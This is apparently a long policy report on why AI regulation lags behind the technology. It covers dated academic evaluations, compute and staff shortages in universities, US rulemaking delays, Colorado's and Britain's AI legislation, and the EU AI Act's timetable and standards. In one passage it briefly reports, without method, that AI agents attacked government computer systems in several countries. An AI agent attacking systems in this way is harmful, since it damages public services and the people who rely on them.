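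A finding that a model can do something tends to stay relevant longer than a finding that it cannot. If a test shows that a 2024 model could help an attacker write malicious software, officials have reason to worry about later models, which tend to be more capable, unless their makers have added safeguards. A finding that the 2024 model could not help gives no assurance about a 2026 model. It is also harder to show that a model cannot do something, since the researchers may have used a cheap version or the wrong settings. Some models have an optional reasoning mode, which lets them work through a problem at length before answering. Among the papers on such models that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 21% reported whether the mode was on.

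The tenants' study could mislead an official. Suppose it finds that GPT-4o gives poor advice about eviction, but its abstract concludes that "AI" gives poor legal advice. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts generalise in this way, and that the odds of an abstract doing so have been rising by about 23% a year. An official who reads only the abstract in 2026 might decide that no rule is needed because nobody will rely on such poor advice. Another might write a rule against the particular errors in the study, which newer models may no longer make.

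GPT-4o is a realistic choice for the example because it was the most common main model in papers published in early 2026, more than six months after GPT-5 came out. Iacono reports that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems on a test of fixing bugs in real software and GPT-5 solved 74.9%, though OpenAI also changed its testing conditions between the two.

Governments and companies often keep using a model long after its maker has released a better one. If a city's housing office still ran its advice service on GPT-4o, a regulator inspecting the service would need to know about that model, and the old study would be the right evidence. Gringras and Salahshoor similarly write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not rerun any of the studies on newer models, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change.

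### The gap in resources

Universities do not build the systems that lawmakers worry about most. According to Stanford HAI, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while universities produced one on their own and five with companies. Academics still wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024 and most of the 100 most cited ones. Industry's contribution to that top 100 fell from 19 papers in 2022 to six in 2024.

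University researchers are severely short of graphics processors, the chips on which AI models run. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Governments spend far less than companies. In 2021 the American government put $1.5 billion into academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

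Shared national facilities help a little. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American pilot scheme, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. The benefits may be uneven, since researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of the NSF's existing shared computers between 2014 and 2023.

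It is less clear how much the shortage of chips harms research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) looked at papers from leading conferences on language processing. Papers with industry authors reported the most computing power, but more power did not guarantee more influence. The survey in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more cited work, though simply having more chips made only a modest difference. Neither result shows cause and effect, since strong groups attract both money and citations.

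The tenants' study would need hardly any chips, because the group could pay the companies to run its questions on their own computers. Price and permission matter more for this kind of work. Gringras and Salahshoor worry that, without grants for access, only a few wealthy laboratories with industry ties will be able to test the best models thoroughly, and everyone else will keep studying older ones that are free.

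### Researchers who move to companies

Universities also lose AI researchers to industry. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States through census and publication records. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Over the same period, annual earnings for the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Researchers who moved permanently to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year and took out many more patents, so the public learns less from them.

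Pay is only part of what draws researchers to companies. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind because research on the safety of the most advanced models needs data, computing power and money. It also cites the census study's finding that about 70% of those who moved were still in companies five years later.

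The shift to industry shows some signs of reversing among new graduates. In the United States and Canada, 79 new holders of AI doctorates took academic jobs in 2022 and 145 did so in 2024, while the number joining companies hardly changed, from 280 to 288, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies still hired 63% of the 2024 group. But in newer data from the Computing Research Association, which cover all of computing rather than AI alone, industry was still the top destination for new American doctorates, and its share had grown. New enrolments in computer science doctorates fell by 15% in 2025, so universities will have fewer graduates to recruit in a few years.

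Professors seem to be moving to AI companies faster than before. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a July 2026 article by 张 based on reporting by The Information, names several who had left for Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that year. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. These are individual accounts. The Atlantic's rough tally, cited by 爱范儿, found more than 80 current or former professors at four AI companies, but there is no earlier tally to compare it with.

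These departures also matter for governance. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. Legislatures can still call company scientists as witnesses, but those scientists would be testifying about their employers' products.

### What slow research does better

Some research questions take a long time to answer, whoever asks them. Researchers can't tell whether pupils who use a chatbot learn more over a school year until the year ends. Other questions aren't profitable to answer. A company earns little by finding out whether tenants without a lawyer act on bad advice from a free chatbot, though a housing ministry might badly want to know. Universities can study both kinds of question if somebody pays. Allen and Taufer fear that funding is moving towards fewer, larger projects on national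 priorities, which would leave less room for these questions.

Academics are also more independent than company scientists, but their independence is limited because companies run six of the ten access schemes in *After the Award* and can set the terms. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports evidence that industry has affected which safety questions researchers study.

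Another strength of university research, at least in principle, is that other researchers can repeat a study to check its result. Replication requires authors to describe what they did, and academics are not always better at this than companies. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) compared papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and found that those with industry authors had documented their methods more fully since 2018. Companies may publish only work that gives nothing away to rivals, which would make openness easier. Gabashvili warns against judging research by how recent its models are, because that would discourage people from repeating old tests or deliberately studying older models.

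### Proposed repairs

None of the three studies recommends that universities simply publish faster. Gabashvili proposes releasing the evidence separately from the finished article. Researchers would post a dated package of model names, test dates, methods, code and results as soon as it was ready and add new versions later, while a journal reviewed the conclusions at its own pace. In the tenants' study, officials could see the chatbots' answers months before the article appeared.

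Iacono proposes that authors update only the claims likely to change. When a journal accepts a paper, the authors would add a short note listing the models released since their tests. If an important conclusion might have changed, they would run a small, preselected set of the hardest or most revealing cases on a newer model and publish the result beside the original. They would also attribute a result, such as a score of 68%, to a named model version on a given date instead of to language models in general.

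Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist. Most papers could address its core in about two sentences that name the exact model, state what level of AI ability the conclusions cover and report whether reasoning was on. The two authors want journals to enforce the checklist, and funders to require disclosure and pay for access to current models. Disclosure would only let officials see how old the evidence was, while paid access could make it newer, at a higher cost.

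Nobody has yet shown that these measures work. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, which could show whether the gap has narrowed but not why. Updates also need somebody to do them, and a professor whose promotion depends on new papers gains little from rerunning a 2024 test on a 2026 model. None of the proposals would change how universities promote people.

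## What sets the speed of legislatures, agencies and courts

A legislator who has read an up-to-date study still has to turn its findings into an enforceable rule. In the United States this usually means a statute from Congress and then a detailed rule from an agency.

### A rule from start to finish

Suppose Congress wants employers to test AI hiring software for bias before they use it. The table shows the steps. The times for drafting and for notice and comment come from a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) discusses their study.

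| Step | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress gives an agency the power to act | Months to many years, and most bills never pass |
| Drafting | Staff gather evidence and write a proposal | About 4 years on average for the 90 rules |
| Cost analysis | The agency estimates costs and benefits, in most detail for rules that affect the economy by $100 million a year or more | Overlaps with drafting |
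| White House review | The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs checks significant rules, once before the proposal and again before the final rule | Up to 90 days each time, with extensions |
| Notice and comment | The agency publishes the proposal, takes comments, answers them and issues the final rule | Usually 30 to 60 days for the comments, and about 1.5 years in all for the 90 rules |
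| Court challenge | People whom the rule harms ask a court to strike it down | Often a year or more |

The hiring rule would take about five and a half years at the pace of the air pollution rules, not counting the time to pass the statute or resolve any lawsuit. OpenAI would replace its flagship model 30 times in that period at its recent average pace. Limits on a whole industry's emissions are harder to write than most rules, but a first rule on a new technology is unlikely to be easy either.

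An agency that has good cause, such as an emergency, can move faster by skipping the proposal and the public comments, though courts read that exception narrowly.

State agencies can be slow too. In November 2020, California's voters passed a privacy law that told the state to write rules on automated decisions. The state finished them in September 2025. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes this part of the law as essentially a placeholder until then. Businesses must comply with the rules from 1 January 2027.

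### Safeguards and delays

Public comments let the people who must obey a rule point out mistakes before it takes effect. Colorado's attorney general took comments on draft AI rules in September 2026 and published a revised draft on 6 October, a round that took about a month. In its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, still objected to much of the new draft but acknowledged "a number of constructive revisions" in response to the first round.

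Cost analysis makes an agency check whether a rule's benefits justify its costs, although for AI the agency would have to estimate the cost of testing products that change every few months. White House review helps keep agencies from contradicting one another but also lets a president's staff hold back a rule for political reasons. When a rule has barely changed since it was proposed, reviewing it a second time mostly adds delay.

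Court review protects people from careless rules and careless repeals. In 1983, in the *State Farm* case, the Supreme Court stopped the Reagan administration from scrapping a requirement that cars have automatic seat belts or airbags, because the car safety agency had not properly justified the repeal.

Much of the work that court review creates for agencies comes before anybody sues. According to Pierce, courts reject a proposal if it does not adequately foreshadow the final rule, or if it leaves out a study on which the agency later relies. Staff therefore spend thousands of hours on each proposal, which can run to hundreds of pages. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general" statement of a rule's basis and purpose, but the federal appeals court in Washington warned agencies not to take those words literally.

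This defensive drafting also weakens the comment stage. An agency that has spent four years on a nearly finished text has good reason to resist large changes, because a court might strike down a very different final rule for lack of public notice. The problem would be worse for AI rules, because new evidence is likely to arrive during the comment period.

Some procedures have protected very little. In the 1960s and 1970s, lower courts made agencies hold trial-style hearings, with witnesses, before issuing certain rules. The Supreme Court, which had described such hearings as "nigh interminable", ended this practice in decisions in 1973 and 1978. The time a draft spends in a queue also protects nobody, but the studies of rulemaking measure total time without separating waiting from work.

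### The ossification dispute

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) found only a small difference in how long the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife, took to finish rules before and after 1975. In the usual account, rulemaking ossified, or slowed down, in the 1970s as Congress, the White House and above all the courts placed new demands on agencies, so rules issued after 1975 should have taken much longer. The study covered 2,718 rules that the department issued through notice and comment between 1950 and 1990, and measured the time from each proposal to the final rule. The department finished most of them within a year of the proposal and the vast majority within two. The Yackees concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was "mixed at best".

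Pierce, a law professor who had long believed in ossification and admitted that he was not neutral, replied that the Yackees had started the clock too late. In the 90 air pollution rules, the work before the proposal took more than twice as long as the work after it. He applied that ratio, 4 to 1.5, to an Interior rule that took two years after its proposal:

2 × (4 + 1.5) / 1.5 ≈ 7.3 years

His claim that most of the Interior rules really took six to eight years comes from this calculation. It assumes that a rule took two years after its proposal, which is near the slow end of the Yackees' data. Most of the Interior rules took a year or less, and for a rule that took one year, the same ratio gives about 3.7 years. The calculation also assumes that the department prepared its rules in the same way as the EPA prepared its limits on toxic chemicals. In a shorter version of the article, Pierce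 (2014) presents six to eight years as the conclusion of studies that counted the early work, but the only such study he names in 2012 found about five and a half.

Pierce's second objection is stronger. He writes that believers in ossification do not think it affects every rule. Agencies issue thousands of rules a year, most of them uncontroversial, and only about 100 are economically significant, meaning they affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. We can learn little about those 100 from an average across all Interior rules. But Pierce concedes that nobody had studied a large set of economically significant rules either, and that most of the evidence of ossification came from studies of one or a few rules.

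He also disputes the choice of dates. He says that courts had been slowing agencies down since before 1975 and that Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 partly reversed this, so comparing the years before and after 1975 cannot show much. He would rather compare rules from before and after 1906, when Congress first imposed procedures on an agency and told courts to review its decisions. Under an 1852 statute, a board of inspectors took only five years to do what was needed to reduce steamboat explosions, without any court review. The federal car safety agency later took 20 years to issue a rule on one well-known hazard. These two examples were chosen to make a point, so they can't show how typical either case was.

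In a 2009 report, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, measured how long 16 rules from several agencies took, including the early work. In 2012 it did the same for 58 workplace standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

| Count | Rules | Period measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | 2,718 Interior rules, 1950–1990 | Proposal to final rule | Most within 1 year, the vast majority within 2 |
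| Wagner, Barnes and Peters | 90 EPA air pollution rules | Start of work to final rule | About 5.5 years on average |
| Government Accountability Office, 2009 | 16 rules | Start of work to final rule | About 4 years on average, from 1 to nearly 14 |
| Government Accountability Office, 2012 | 58 workplace standards, 1981–2010 | Start of work to final rule | More than 7 years on average, from 15 months to 19 years |

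The Interior figures are good evidence that agencies can issue routine rules quickly once they have a proposal. The 2009 audit is too small to give a reliable average, but its range shows how much the time depends on the rule. The air pollution and workplace figures each cover many rules, but only from agencies that regulate dangerous substances and conditions, where industry has a lot to lose and the science is difficult. A first AI rule would probably resemble those rules more than a routine Interior rule, though a later update to a number in it might go much faster.

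These counts don't show how long is too long. Pierce suggests judging agencies by the deadlines Congress sets, which agencies rarely meet. That test would be fair only if the deadlines were realistic, and Congress loses nothing by setting tight ones.

In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI now runs a greater risk of losing in court, so it has more reason to wait for Congress.

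### What lawmakers gain by waiting

Individual legislators often gain little by acting early. The political scientist David Mayhew argued in 1974 that members of Congress want above all to be re-elected, so they look for things they can claim credit for. Introducing a bill is an easy way to do this. By September 2026 members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

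Passing a bill is risky for politicians because a law creates losers who know whom to blame. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, and that politicians therefore often put avoiding blame first. Voters would notice if an AI rule led a company to cancel a data centre, but not if the rule prevented an accident.

The two-year congressional calendar adds to the delay, because bills that have not passed by the end of a Congress expire. If the dozens of AI bills are still pending in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

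A crisis can change these incentives for a while, because doing nothing becomes the choice that attracts blame. In the autumn of 2026, news organisations reported that AI agents had attacked government computer systems in Australia, the United States and Canada, and an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about the industry. American lawmakers became more willing to regulate AI development, but McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that progress might not be quick.

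John Kingdon, who studied how subjects reach the political agenda, used the term "policy windows" for limited opportunities to get a proposal adopted. He argued in 1984 that they favour proposals that already exist, since a window can close before anybody has drafted a new one. For example, after a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI. The government promised to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already under way, and to add an amendment on government services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The bill would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. It is mainly about computer security, and Burnham has acknowledged that it does not fully address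 the wider problems of AI.

Legislatures also have few technical staff of their own. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science, and they have since relied more on other advisers and on lobbyists. Britain has built up more expertise in its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It has more than 100 technical experts, according to a speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Britain's ordinary regulators have fewer resources. At least 13 of them have some responsibility for AI, none deals only with AI, and in February 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that a lack of money and staff was the greatest obstacle, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

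Narayan drew a lesson from the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament's first laws to protect children in factories achieved little because nobody enforced them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. A legislature that passes a law without funding inspectors gets the credit immediately, but the public may wait years for the protection.

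### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies can slow lawmaking by asking for more time, without defeating any law. In Colorado, the Chamber of Commerce asked that the duties in the state's AI rules begin at least 12 months after the final text came out or, failing that, for a grace period or staged dates. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that banking and technology groups also pressed the attorney general about the short timetable.

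The complaint was partly fair. The state planned to issue the final rules shortly before they took effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general's office had promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that the promise does not bind future decisions. Attorney General Phil Weiser has reached his term limit and leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to keep the promise.

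Companies have spent much more on lobbying as lawmakers have paid more attention to AI. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Campaign commitments are now far larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law on the most advanced models. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the opposing side.

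These sums show what companies want, but not that the money changed any vote. The threat of spending could be enough to make legislators elsewhere avoid the subject after seeing what happened to Bores, but that effect would be very hard to measure.

### Congress and the state laws

Congress has argued fiercely over whether states may regulate AI at all. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, a principle lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies supported the ban, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

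In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration thought too burdensome. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move against state AI laws since then and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But an agency rule can override state law if Congress has given the agency that power, so the dispute is largely about what existing statutes allow.

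In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a more modest draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

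Supporters of pre-emption argue that a company can't sensibly follow 50 different laws, and that the largest firms would cope with them best. The main argument against pre-emption is that states move faster than Congress, which has debated AI laws while states have passed them. Since 1 October 2026, for example, Connecticut has required employers that give official notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved. If Congress overrode such laws without replacing them with anything comparable, the decision delay would start again from zero. A three-year limit would reduce that risk only if Congress used the time to write a rule.

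By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard could follow.

### Colorado's law of 2024

Colorado passed a broad AI law early, then spent two years reconsidering it. The Colorado AI Act required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about things such as jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024 and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

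Colorado's legislature normally sits for only 120 days a year, from January to May, and it did not agree on changes to the state's AI law in the 2025 session. Governor Jared Polis called a special session that August, mainly about the budget. Legislators again failed to agree on a new text and postponed the law's start date to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act. The state suspended enforcement after the lawsuit, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. A lawsuit can thus delay a law within weeks, long before a court decides whether it is valid.

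LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed the Act on 14 May and replaced it with a narrower one. The new law focuses more on how AI systems affect people and less on the technology itself, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the first version. If the Chamber of Commerce got its 12-month delay, the wait would be more than three and a half years.

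Nobody has yet had to comply with the AI law that Colorado passed in 2024. In the meantime, people turned down for a job or a loan by biased software have had to rely on older discrimination law. But the delay let legislators replace the 2024 law, which many of them thought unworkable, before firms had spent heavily on complying with it. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how much better the new law is, and nobody can know that until it has been in force for some time.

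### Britain's missing bill

Britain has no state laws to override, and a government with a large majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a bill within months. Its delay in regulating AI is therefore mostly a choice. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After it won, the King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". They introduced no AI bill in that session, and the next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, did not mention one (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

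The same sentence of the manifesto also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and the government has acted on that promise. Narayan has said he was proud to be the minister who banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. That practice had identifiable victims, and few people defended it. A law on the most powerful models, by contrast, would address harms that are mostly still predicted and would impose duties on some of the world's richest companies.

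Parliament's procedures are also slow. The Joint Committee on Human Rights stopped taking written evidence for its AI inquiry on 5 September 2025 and held hearings until late February 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. In September 2026 it called for a comprehensive AI law, and the government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The reply came more than 14 months after the evidence deadline, about as long as an academic study can take from grant application to publication.

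Pressure grew in September 2026, when more than 70 members of the two houses asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government said this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Narayan argued that Britain had in effect banned it already, because copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there and the country lacked the necessary power and data centres. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban.

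The government also argues that a national law would achieve little, since foreign companies build the leading models and anyone can download some of the others. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made this case on 6 December. Parliament cannot stop a training run in California, but it can set conditions for companies that want British customers, and the government seems to agree. In October it proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies wherever they are based and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

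Burnham wants international principles before a British law, and he has given no date for the law. He hopes that the G20, a group of large economies, will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in November 2027, though he acknowledges that governments may need to start on safeguards sooner. A bill introduced immediately after the summit would reach Parliament more than three years after the manifesto and less than two years before the next general election is due.

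## How the delays add up: the EU AI Act from 2021 to 2028

The European Union passed a general AI law, the AI Act, while Britain was still deciding whether to have one. The Act's dates are public, so anyone can add up the delays and compare the total with how quickly the technology developed.

### The arithmetic

Regulatory lag (L) is the sum of recognition delay (R), decision delay (D) and application delay (A):

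L = R + D + A

If a measure of AI ability doubles every T months, it doubles n = L / T times during a lag of L months and grows by a factor of 2^n.

The Commission proposed the Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, on 21 April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so D was about 39 months. The duties will begin to apply on 2 December 2027, so A will be about 40 months, for a total of about 79 months.

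This total excludes R because the starting date is open to dispute, as it was with Ogburn's accident figures. Counting from April 2018, when the Commission published its first AI strategy, would bring the lag to 115 months.

The table applies two published doubling times for METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing.

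| Period | Months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to the original start date, August 2026 | 63 | 9 doublings, 512-fold growth | 15.8 doublings, about 55,000-fold |
| Proposal to the new start date, December 2027 | 79 | 11.3 doublings, about 2,500-fold | 19.8 doublings, about 880,000-fold |
| The postponement alone | 16 | 2.3 doublings, about 5-fold | 4 doublings, 16-fold |

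The four-month doubling time describes recent models, so applying it back to 2021 exaggerates the growth. A doubling time of seven months until March 2025, the date of METR's original data, and four months after that gives about 15 doublings, or roughly 30,000-fold growth. The last year of the period is a forecast. METR was already struggling to measure horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, so the largest numbers may be impossible to check.

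### Rules about uses and rules about models

A law can outlast huge growth in AI ability if its terms do not depend on that ability. The high-risk rules depend mostly on what people use a system for. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists sorting CVs, scoring exams and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Unfair rejection harms job applicants in much the same way whether the employer uses a simple program from 2021 or an AI agent from 2027, so the rule still covers the right case after 11 doublings.

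A rule about what a model can do goes out of date much faster. Suppose that in April 2021 the EU had put its duties on any AI able to complete software tasks that take a person an hour. No system could do that at the time, so the rule would have covered nothing. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on such tasks. By December 2027, the rule would probably cover nearly every new model from a large company, including models used only to edit emails. The Act has one rule that depends on a feature of the model, a compute threshold for general-purpose AI models.

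Rules about uses have weaknesses too. Legislators can list only the uses they know about, and the list may not cover a system with no particular use. The detailed duties can also become outdated even when the list is still right. For example, the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which is easier to arrange for a program that ranks 50 applicants than for an agent that also interviews them and writes the rejection letters.

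### A draft from before ChatGPT

The Commission's 2021 draft covered only AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, as Tekla Emborg pointed out in *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). OpenAI had opened GPT-3, a large language model, to selected developers in June 2020, but few people outside the field had used such a model. The drafters could only guess how these models would affect schools and offices, which is the information problem Collingridge described.

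OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal. The Act needed the agreement of the Parliament and of the Council, which represents the national governments. Each settles its own amendments to a proposal, and the two then negotiate a shared text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. The Council settled its position within a week of ChatGPT's release, and the Parliament did so in June 2023. The European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), lists a chapter on general-purpose models among their changes.

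Emborg wrote that negotiators were still fighting over the most advanced models in the final weeks before the political deal of December 2023, and that companies had lobbied to keep these models out of the Act. It is hard to tell how much time this added, because the talks ended about a year after ChatGPT's release and a law with 113 articles might have needed that year anyway.

The chapter on general-purpose models was added late, but it applied before the high-risk rules that had been in the draft from the start. Its duties began on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. One reason is that the chapter depended on fewer organisations. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the Commission alone supervises the makers of these models. The Commission has pointed these companies to a code of practice,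 and by October 2026 it had not yet requested any harmonised standards for them. The high-risk duties depended on two standards bodies and 27 national governments.

### A law in stages

The Act's rules apply in stages. The table gives the main dates after the 2026 amendments.

| Date | What applies | Months after the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 45 |
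| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake | 63 |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 67 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 87 |

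The Act's rules take effect in stages, with later dates for those that need more preparation. A company can obey the ban on social scoring by not doing it, but to sell high-risk software it must set up risk management, keep technical documents and logs, and assess its product against the Act before the sale. The original timetable gave companies two years from the Act's entry into force to do this for stand-alone systems and three years for AI in regulated products.

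### The missing standards

Lawmakers set the timetable expecting companies to have harmonised standards that turn general duties, such as risk management, into steps an engineer can follow and an inspector can check.

In May 2023 the Commission asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the high-risk rules by April 2025. Meeting that date would have given companies about 16 months to apply the standards before August 2026. They missed it, and in June 2025 the Commission moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed. CEN-CENELEC released a draft of the first standard, EN 18286, for comment in October 2025.

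CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and since 14 October companies that follow it have been presumed to comply with the duties it supports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The presumption began about 41 months after the request for the standard and two months after the original deadline for those duties. This first technical standard therefore took slightly longer than the Act itself, which took 39 months to go from the Commission's proposal to law.

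CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first standard as a framework for how a company governs and documents its work on AI systems. Separate standards will cover other subjects, such as cybersecurity and bias. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed seven of these in July. Four were out for public comment, including those on risk management and cybersecurity. The standards bodies were still working through comments on computer vision and expected to publish the drafts on bias and data quality for comment in September. In October, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, all the standards except EN 18286 were still in development.

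EN 18286 took about 12 months to go from public comment to legal effect. If the drafts on bias and data quality went out for comment in September 2026 as planned and moved at the same pace, they would take effect around September 2027. Companies would then have less than three months to apply them, instead of the 16 in the original plan. This forecast is weak because it relies on a single case, and a standard on bias will probably cause more argument than one on paperwork.

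The standards were late for several reasons. The experts began work more than a year before the Act was final, so the text they were turning into standards was still changing. They must also agree with one another, and national standards bodies then vote. The standards also have to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that a standard that suits one of these fields can be almost useless in another.

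Published research gives the experts limited help with the more technical standards. The typical 2025 paper in Gabashvili's data tested a model released about 18 months earlier, so an expert relying on newly published tests in October 2025 would mostly have read about models from the spring of 2024. This lag matters little for a standard on quality management, but more for one on cybersecurity.

Others worry about who writes the standards and how openly. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission in November to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). More openness could make the standards fairer, but wider consultation may take longer.

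### The missing authorities

Late standards received most of the blame for the delay. Laura Caroli, who worked on the Parliament's side of the negotiations, thinks national governments deserve more of it. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025), she points out that the standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. The Act cannot work without national authorities to enforce it.

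Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are already on sale and can impose fines. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that test certain high-risk systems before sale, including some biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices. A country without a notifying authority cannot approve any testing bodies, and if there are too few testing bodies, makers of those systems have to wait.

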